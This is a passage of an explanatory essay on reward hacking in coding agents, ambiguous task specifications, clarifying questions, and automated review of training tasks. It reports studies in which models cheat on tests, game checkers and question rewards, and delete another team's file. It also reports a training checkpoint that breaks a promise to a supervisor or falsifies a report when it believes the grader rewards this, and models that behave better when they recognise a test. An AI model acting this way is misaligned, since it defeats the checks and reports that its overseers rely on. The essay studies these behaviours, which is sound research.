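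In the software repairs, strict wording had much less effect and the option to stop had much more, possibly because a model that has failed several times and has no accepted way to give up keeps trying whatever remains. Letting models resubmit after feedback raised the average cheating rate across all models on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%. The option to stop had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so this explanation doesn't cover every model.

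Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, so the results also don't fit the idea that they cheat only when honest work is too hard for them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating successfully in a large project also requires understanding the code. Failed attempts don't count, so a low cheating rate can reflect a lack of skill as well as restraint. For example, GPT-4.1 rarely passed the conflicting repairs, but that alone doesn't show that it is more cooperative than GPT-5.

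### Sensitivity to the grader

In *ImpossibleBench*, the text and the tests conflict, so a program that passes is following the tests rather than the text. In most training they agree, and a model that does what the author wants behaves the same as one that does whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, their term for an automatic checker, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

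The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the grader's preference as fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the task because a capable model might disbelieve the statement, or recognize a test and act accordingly. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

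An early version of the method ran into a problem that concerns the cooperative reader directly. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and then starts using it, it may be after reward. But it may also have inferred that users like that style too, since graders are supposed to reflect what people want. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. In one copy of the model, for instance, the documents taught that the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R*₁ is the rate of single quotation marks in the first copy and *R*₂ the rate in the second, the measure is

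gap = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive gap means the behaviour followed the grader. Log-odds keep the measure meaningful when a style is already almost universal or very rare.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly matched the authority each version was trained to please. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, though less than the original model had.

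Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed the grader. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

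Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows the proportion of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
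|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and went ahead. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

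The promise was unambiguous, so misunderstanding is unlikely. The late checkpoint could keep it, and usually did when it expected to be rewarded for doing so. This is better evidence of exploitation than a later admission would be, because the checkpoint's behavior changed with the expected reward while the task stayed the same. Training can select for exploitation even if the model has no representation of the checker, but in this run it seems to have strengthened a general tendency to work out what the checker rewards.

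The result applies to unfinished, unreleased versions of one OpenAI model. The late checkpoint's sensitivity might also depend on its recall of the documents, although the researchers tested several such explanations and found none adequate. A comparison with models that outsiders had trained to hack supports the link with reward, but the effect varied widely. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

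### The case for a cooperative model

The o3 checkpoints lacked the training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and behave honestly, so they may be a poor guide to how finished products behave. Developers reward many things besides passing tests, and a model trained on human writing has already learned a lot about how to work out what people mean. On this view, a well-trained model remains a cooperative reader and goes wrong mainly where the text is unclear, the task is broken or a developer has left a flaw in its training.

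The best current support comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

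Optimization against checkers therefore doesn't always produce a model that cheats often. These are all capable models from major developers, yet the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's newer Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI also found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

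Many models also follow instructions that conflict with a payoff. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested twelve models with such instructions, and seven followed them in both parts of the test. However, following a clear instruction is only part of cooperation, since a model that exploits a loophole can also comply with the wording.

The effect of explicit rules also supports the cooperative view, though less decisively. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest set, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some models may not have known that searching the internet for a published solution was against the rules. But because the strictest set also penalized cheating, a reader who responds only to penalties would have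 cheated less too. Under those instructions, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

#### What the rates leave open

Gray Swan's 62.8% rate combines several kinds of unacceptable conduct. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file another team was still using. That might be exploitation, or the agent might have carelessly failed to realize that the file mattered. An unknown share of the 62.8% is therefore knowing exploitation.

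Small differences between models mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For example, Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare because they depend on the tasks, the definition and the detection method. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its counts of cheating show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

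A low cheating rate also doesn't show why a model refrained. The model may have followed the author's purpose, or it may have expected the evaluators to penalize cheating. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with the user over the grader because they recognized the choice as a test. The late o3 checkpoint would have looked fairly honest to anyone who tested it only after it had learned that honesty was rewarded.

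Models' behaviour can also change quickly when they learn what work will be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six current models, with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

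Vaid's other results count against the idea that agents copy accepted cheats in good faith. A cooperative newcomer might do so, since colleagues' accepted work is normally a guide to what an employer wants. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which a cooperative reader should have known to avoid. And when agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record.

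A rate of 0.8% is still reassuring for someone who wants to use a finished model, because on tasks like Gray Swan's the model usually behaves as a cooperative reader would, whatever the reason. It is less reassuring for a developer who plans to train the model further. In the earlier selection example, a hack that started in only 0.8% of rollouts would still become the most common behavior, after about 8.8 units of time instead of 4.0.

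## Can a model ask what the author meant?

A single remark from the author would often correct a model's misunderstanding of a specification. Human readers get such remarks by asking, and they can learn more from the exchange than they asked for. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi describe 34 simulated interviews about ideas for new software. Seven software engineers and eleven experts in fields such as medicine and art history played the customers, and Ferrari always played the analyst. The team collected 232 remarks that he had found ambiguous.

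Many of these ambiguities revealed tacit knowledge, which the researchers define as what a customer knows but does not pass on to the analyst. For example, an art historian wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He had not thought it relevant that many photographs of paintings existed only on paper. The analyst assumed they were digital and asked which file format they were in, which let the historian correct the mistake.

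A question can also change what the customer wants. A physician wanted a system that would stop general practitioners from sending patients to dermatologists unnecessarily. The analyst pointed out that one of his examples, about patients who had received the wrong drug, was a different problem. The physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognize when a condition could be severe. Ferrari and colleagues count this as a goal that neither side knew about before the conversation.

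Only 9% of the software engineers' ambiguous remarks, and 4% of the other experts', led to no discovery of either kind. The researchers call these figures merely informative because they conducted the interviews and classified the results themselves. The sample also leaves out misreadings the analyst never noticed because, as with the pump requirement, they prompted no question.

### An episode with nobody to ask

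In a typical training episode, the policy can write a question, but nobody answers. If the episode ends there, the checker rejects the rollout because it contains no working program.

Suppose a requirement has two equally plausible readings, the tests accept only one, and the policy can implement either without error. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.5, while asking earns nothing. If four of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group pass, a rollout that ends with a question has an advantage of −1, the same as a wrong guess. The update makes asking less likely, even though the author would probably have preferred a question to a guess.

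Asking benefits a model only if a reply raises its chance of passing or the checker rewards the question itself. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training methods, which reward completed tasks and answers that people prefer, don't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Most benchmarks share this weakness, because an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asked.

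In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do when they have to guess. They took 1,304 short programming tasks from two established benchmarks. A language model rewrote each description four times, once with an ambiguous word, once with an ambiguous sentence structure, once with an ambiguous phrase and once with a detail missing. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewrites individually. Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 then wrote five programs for each version, and the researchers graded the programs with the original tests.

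The share of programs that passed fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Much of this drop comes from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on tasks from one benchmark, BigCodeBench. Its losses there were nearly the same for all four kinds of ambiguity, and no other model lost much more than 10 points on those tasks, so something besides the wording may have caused them. Without GPT-4, the average loss is about 4.2 points.

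A failed test also doesn't always mean that the model misread the text. One original task asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and the rewrite left out the word "odd". For 3526, the tests require 15, but a program that multiplies all the digits returns 180. That result fits the new text better, and the model would have had to ask what was meant to arrive at 15.

The models' output gave some signs of uncertainty that a developer could use. On the tasks from the other benchmark, HumanEval+, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that GPT-4 had written for the same description. Test results differed within 14% of pairs for the original descriptions and 28% for the ambiguous ones. Asking the models directly whether a description was ambiguous was less useful. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the ambiguous descriptions, but only about half of those it flagged were ambiguous. It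 apparently flagged almost everything, so its flags could not be used to decide when a question was worth asking.

### Do models ask when they can?

Other researchers have given coding agents someone to ask, usually a second language model that plays the user and has the full specification. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened the 500 problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified to leave out important details. They gave agents either the short or the full version, with instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees. These ranged from a neutral note that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that questions were critical to success.

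| Model | Asked nothing about a short description, neutral instructions | Asked nothing about a short description, strong encouragement | Asked needlessly about a full description, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

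When the instructions encouraged questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, but DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger. Only Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished the two kinds of description well. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved fully described problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Training that never rewarded questions could produce this pattern, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

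When the researchers made questions compulsory, every model solved more problems than it had without them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

Trinh and colleagues used newer models and harder gaps. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software projects and half involving database queries. In one database task, for example, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops without being told how short a quick stop had to be. The agent could ask a tool questions. The tool returned the missing information if a question targeted it, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

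When given all the information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, the rate was 39% for Claude Opus 4.6, 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for GPT-5.3-Codex. On the software tasks, no model exceeded 10%. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude detected it more often, but in 45% of one class of its failures it recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

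These rates are low partly because of how the test works. An agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap, so an agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass about 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. Their results show what happens when guessing fails, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary work.

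*AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes two similar failures in agents that operate apps for a user. Some agents carry on without noticing that a task is missing information, and others notice but invent the information. *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, and it proposes a separate procedure for finding and filtering questions.

The most recent evidence is *SWE-Clar*, for which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. They told the agents to clarify the client's request before programming, so the experiment tests how well models ask more than whether they ask. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without a client to question, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%.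 Of the nine models tested with a client to question, GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%.

Answers therefore help a great deal, but the agents stopped asking too early. By the time they finished, they had fully uncovered, on average, between 34% and 54% of the initially hidden requirements. Getting an answer also did not guarantee understanding. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the models on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of their responses were wrong, and others were incomplete.

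People often leave a point open because they can raise it later, but the agents did worse when they could ask questions throughout the work instead of only beforehand. Luna's completion rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Luna and Flash were the two cheapest models in the study, so stronger models might cope better.

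Asking every question at the start misses gaps that become visible only during the work. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the description. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could at least inspect the client's files before they finished asking questions.

### Rewards for questions

Developers can reward questions directly. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward based on the share of gaps the model had uncovered. On tasks it had not seen, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

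The numbers in such a reward set how much of the user's time a useful answer is worth. With +0.3 for a useful question and −0.1 for a useless one, asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a gap exceeds 25%. The policy can therefore ask three useless questions for every useful one without a net penalty. For evaluation, Trinh and colleagues used a stricter measure, the harmonic mean of the share of useful questions and the share of gaps resolved. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are useful, scores only 14.5%.

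Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model, CLARITI, only to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rejected task success as a reward because it would have required running the whole coding agent for every set of questions. Instead, another model graded whether the questions avoided asking for something the description already says, were specific, could be answered by the user, and concerned information that helps the agent.

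The first two criteria are meant to block ways of gaming the others. A policy told that a build failed with exit code 1 could ask which exit code the build returned. The user can answer that, so the question would earn the reward for answerability without producing any new information. A policy could also learn a few stock questions, such as which software version the user has, and use them on every task. A policy can exploit a reward for questions just as it can exploit any other checker.

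| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three of the 250 problems, so the more notable result is that it needed about 40% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the third row that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its input. The evidence is weak, since that version still did slightly better than asking no questions. The share of answerable questions was also similar in both versions, 34% without the reward for answerability and 37% with it.

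### Stand-ins for the author

All these experiments depend on a simulated user, and a bad one can make asking look more useful than it is. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, list known faults, such as being too cooperative and revealing requirements before the agent asks. A simulated user may also help debug the program when the real user could not have. In *Ambig-SWE*, for example, the simulated user could tell agents which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it obtained this information and 38% of the others, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty. A policy trained with such a user could learn to ask for parts of the solution.

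Benchmark designers have responded by restricting what the simulated user can say. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user answers direct questions using a short list of hidden facts and declines to answer others. The paper cites an earlier benchmark whose designers found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with one simulated user, and in 16% after they constrained its behaviour. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) also restricts its simulated user, because leaked information would make the tasks too easy. Li and colleagues had another model review each reply, and it sent back 561 of 4,418, nearly half of which went from wrong to right.

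Some simulated users are convincing. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared records of real and simulated users and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. But a simulated user can sound natural and still approve a broken program. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users and applied four existing evaluation methods, none of which detected more than six. Some of the combined scores were even higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

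Restricting a simulated user prevents leaks, but it also removes some of what made questions valuable in Ferrari's interviews. The art historian's answer corrected an assumption that nobody had anticipated, and the physician's answer revised the goal. A simulated user with a fixed list of facts can't do either. If paper photographs aren't on the list, a question about file formats counts as irrelevant. So these experiments measure how well a model retrieves information that someone has already written down, which is only part of what people gain by asking for clarification.

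### Reward in place of an answer

When a policy has nobody to ask, the checker's verdicts are the only response to its guesses. Suppose a task statement doesn't say what a program should return when it cannot read its input. The tests require −1, but the policy initially returns 0 in 90% of rollouts and −1 in 10%. If the programs are otherwise correct, those that return −1 always pass and those that return 0 always fail. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of −1 then rise by 1 per unit of time. −1 becomes the more common choice after about 2.2 units, compared with 4.0 for the easier reading in the earlier example.

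Without asking, the policy has learned what the tests require, which is one test author's arbitrary choice. To the developer, this may look like better understanding, but if the habit carries over to a project whose author wants 0, the policy will be wrong there more often than before training. If test authors choose different values without any pattern, there is no general rule to learn, and the policy can improve only by memorizing individual tasks or finding out what each test expects.

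An author's answer would arrive before the program is finished and could include a reason that applies elsewhere, such as that the tank has waves, whereas a reward arrives afterwards and indicates only whether the attempt passed. The question might also make the author notice a mistake, but a fixed checker stays the same however many rollouts the model runs. For example, an engineer who had written the pump tests with the minimum in mind might change them if someone asked about waves, much as Project X's workshops let the customer and contractor clarify requirements.

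An agent that can inspect its surroundings may learn what the checker accepts faster than it would by trial and error. METR concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Letting a model report a problem can reduce cheating even if the model gets no answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could report a faulty task and stop.

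### Context a model can find and context it cannot

Missing information is a serious problem only if the model cannot get it elsewhere. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user could name the files that needed changing, but the model could also find them from the code. The Claude Sonnet models explored the project first and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about behaviour they could not determine from the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six when questions were compulsory, including some about details it could have looked up.

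Models also have broad general knowledge from pretraining, and in many fields they probably share more background with a specification's author than a new employee would. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from what it already knew. This result may overstate its ability, since the projects are public and may have been in its training data. General knowledge can also mislead, because it reflects what is usual. Trinh and colleagues attribute the models' poor results on software tasks partly to confident guesses based on common engineering patterns that were wrong for the project.

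*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) proposes a procedure that searches these sources in order. A language model first writes questions about unclear terms, such as what "real-time" means for a server monitor, and looks for answers in the specification itself. If it finds none, it answers from three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. A requirement counts as ambiguous if the answers differ too much. The expert collection then supplies a suggested rewording, but an analyst still has to confirm it because an encyclopedia doesn't record what this customer wants.

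A model can narrow down what to ask without knowing the answer. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) work with timed requirements much like the one for the pumps. One requires that if a first signal exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, a second will decrease "for the next 30 seconds", but it is unclear when those 30 seconds start. Their system writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into ordinary language and compares the translations with the original to find out what to ask. This resembles the implementation proposals that Fricker and colleagues recommended.

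In Fang and colleagues' example, the system asks sensible questions and gets clear answers, but the final formula doesn't match them. The user answers that the 30 seconds begin when the first signal first exceeds 0.2, but the formula applies to the first 30 seconds of the whole recording. It also requires the second signal to stay below 0.5, although the user said that it should decrease by 0.5.

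The pump requirement could fall into any of these categories. If the project contains recordings of past water levels, a model can see the waves in the data. If it knows that engineers in many fields would use the root mean square here, it may suspect that the minimum is wrong. But if only the tank's operator knows that the surface gets rough, the model has to ask or guess. Automatic screening might remove such a task from a training set, but it cannot supply the missing fact.

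An agent can recover some private context when a team gives it their chat history and meeting notes, but Trinh and colleagues expect that some will always remain in people's heads. Search also cannot recover a decision nobody has made yet, such as the physician's new aim, which he settled on only after the analyst questioned his example.

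## Is human-scale review enough?

Requirements engineers try to find ambiguous sentences by having people read the text before anyone builds from it. Alan Davis's test gives a sentence to ten people and compares their interpretations. One of his examples calls for a small display format "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise. If some readers think this includes exactly 12 and others don't, Davis called the sentence "probably ambiguous". Berry and colleagues would call it ambiguous without qualification. They worry about sentences that ten people interpret the same way but an eleventh would interpret differently.

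### Ten readers and 640 rollouts

If each independent reader has a probability *p* of choosing a particular reading, the chance that at least one of *n* readers chooses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1% chance of arriving at a particular reading, the chance that at least one of ten readers does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Davis's test would therefore miss that reading about nine times out of ten. It would take 299 readers to have a 95% chance of finding it. The Project X panel spent two and a half days on 102 requirements, so at that pace 299 people would need about 750 working days in total.

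A policy can easily reach that many readings. If a task comes up in 80 rounds of training, with eight rollouts each time, the policy attempts it 640 times.

| Independent readings | Chance of meeting a 1% reading | Chance of meeting a 0.1% reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 640 | 99.8% | 47% |

Many tasks get fewer rollouts than that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with over 100 million rollouts and a pool of nearly one million tasks, or roughly 100 rollouts per task. If each task had one reading with a 1% chance of appearing per rollout, that reading would appear at least once in about 630,000 tasks. A trick that works on many tasks, such as returning stored answers, would appear about 100 times across the run even if its probability were one in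 a million per rollout.

These figures assume that readers' interpretations are independent, but those of real readers are not. The pump engineers and the handbook's authors all settled on the minimum water level, and the engineers Ribeiro consulted had interpreted each ambiguity as their colleagues did. If one profession in a hundred would read a sentence in an unusual way, and everyone within a profession reads it alike, ten readers from ten professions would have a 10% chance of revealing the unusual reading, while ten from the same profession would have a 1% chance, the same as one reader.

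Rollouts aren't independent readers either, because they all come from one model. While the policy stays unchanged, each rollout is an independent sample of how that model interprets the specification. A reading that one engineer in a hundred would choose might appear in one rollout in a million, in which case 640 rollouts would almost certainly miss it, or it might appear in most rollouts. Once training updates the policy, later rollouts depend on which earlier ones passed.

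If one of ten readers disagrees in Davis's test, the author learns that the sentence needs work, and the other nine do not adopt the odd interpretation. In training, if a rollout follows a rare reading and passes while the rest of its group fails, it gets a large advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to produce that reading again. The author does not find out about the reading unless somebody inspects the rollouts.

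### How developers produce a million tasks

Having three people read each of a million task statements at the Project X panel's pace would take more than 300 working years in total. That estimate covers only the statements, and a programming task also comes with a software project and a set of tests. Developers have therefore automated the writing of tasks and most of the checking.

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen team's pipeline for turning developers' past changes into tasks at a large scale. The team started with about 33.3 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. They discarded very large changes and any without tests, and gave priority to those linked to an issue, a public report of a problem or request. About a million candidates remained, and the issue became the task statement.

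An AI agent then got the project running and wrote a script as the checker. The script could run the developers' own tests or, if those were hard to run separately, new tests written by the agent. The agent revised the script until it distinguished the broken project from the repaired one. The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks. Of these, 90,571 had no linked issue, so the pull request's title and description became the task statement.

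The agent's instructions had a loophole that let a script distinguish the broken version from the repaired one by searching the source code for the text of the repair, without running the code. Chen and colleagues added a detector that rejects such scripts while the agent is still working. In their benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the detector.

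Automation makes it cheap to produce tasks without having people check each one. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) reduced 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 tasks this way. The model calls for setting up 21,692 software projects cost about $1,900.

An issue loses context when it becomes a task statement because its author wrote it for people who could continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that public issues and pull requests often come out of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and contributors. The tests are similarly limited because their authors wrote them to validate one particular change rather than every acceptable solution. The full text of one task in the Qwen team's examples was "do-while loop", but the tests also required a bitwise operator and a related form of assignment.

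Developers can use a model to write fuller task descriptions. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes regenerating descriptions from the code change and its tests, then removing any that are still unclear. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 additional tasks with generated descriptions. A generated description can supply a function name that the tests require, but it describes what the developer did, which may differ from what the users needed. It can also reveal too much about the implementation. A language model compared 509 of these descriptions with reference versions and flagged extra implementation details in 23%, including explicit solutions in 2.4%.

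### The Qwen team's quality judge

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include ambiguous descriptions and tests that don't match the descriptions. They built an AI judge to find such tasks, and it was right about 78.7% of the time on examples labelled by people. The later judge in *The Verification Horizon* separately rates the clarity of the instruction on a four-point scale and classifies the tests as consistent with the text, stricter than the text or more lenient. It can search the project, run commands and read the tests before reaching a verdict.

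In the table, precision is the share of tasks approved by the judge that human annotators also approved. Recall is the share of tasks approved by the annotators that the judge also approved. Each version takes a majority vote of three runs.

| Version of the judge | Clarity: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
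| Qwen-Max with worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with worked examples and the original repair | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

With worked examples, the judge approved no instruction that the annotators considered unclear. But about 24% of the tasks approved by the last version had tests that didn't match the text. At that rate, a pool of a million approved tasks would contain about 240,000 mismatches. The benchmark was small, though, and the percentages fit a set with only 47 aligned tasks, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 37%.

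One of the Qwen team's examples shows why alignment is harder to judge. A clear bug report says that a physics package fails to load when an optional library is missing, but the tests check unrelated physics calculations. Many mismatches are subtler. The original repair probably helped because it shows what the tests were written to accept.

The team also ran a small Qwen model several times on each of a set of tasks. Poor tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it solved often, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym. Developers remove easy tasks because they provide no training signal, but this would leave a larger share of poor ones. For example, if 20% of tasks were faulty, and a model never solved 70% of the faulty tasks and 15% of the sound ones, more than half of the never-solved tasks would be faulty. Reflection discarded terminal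 tasks (jobs done by typing commands) that a strong model failed in every attempt, though it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken.

A Qwen-Turbo model trained on approved tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This is one comparison with one internal model, and two of the three benchmarks also have faulty tests.

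### Faults that three experts missed

SWE-bench Verified is a product of careful human review. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced software engineers check 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark for vague descriptions and for tests that rejected correct work. Three engineers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 18.8%, they required additional functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining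 5.1% had other faults.

One task was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct program without a function of that name failed immediately. In another task, the original pull request had fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

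The 59.4% applies to tasks selected for being hard, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It still comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and three experts had approved each one. Human review had removed many other bad tasks, but a reader who thinks of one sensible solution may not notice that the tests reject another. The engineers used the results of 64 attempts per task to decide which tasks to review again.

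Successful attempts can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An automatic review that treats a passing solution as proof of a clear description would have approved this task.

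### Do automatic reviewers restore the balance?

If policies can produce millions of readings, developers can use models to review millions of tasks. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, an "ambiguity judge" looks for tasks whose text allows several reasonable programs but whose tests accept only some. Where practical, it writes one of the rejected programs and runs it. This resembles Davis's test, except that the dissenting reader supplies a working program. The report also describes a "verifier-strength judge" that tries to write incomplete or incorrect programs that pass the tests.

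*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a collection of tasks for testing agents. Its AI judge and human reviewers follow a similar rule, rejecting a task if the checker would give different verdicts to several correct interpretations. This rule allows ambiguities that don't affect the verdict, whereas Davis's test would flag them.

Unlike requirements engineers, developers can also discard a doubtful task. A customer who needs a pump controller still needs it when the requirement turns out to be ambiguous. Reflection started with several million candidates. In one stage of its review of software tasks, it made three separate model calls for each criterion and rejected a task after any negative verdict. If each call wrongly rejects 10% of sound tasks and these errors are independent, three calls lose about 27% of the sound tasks, which a developer with millions of candidates can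 accept.

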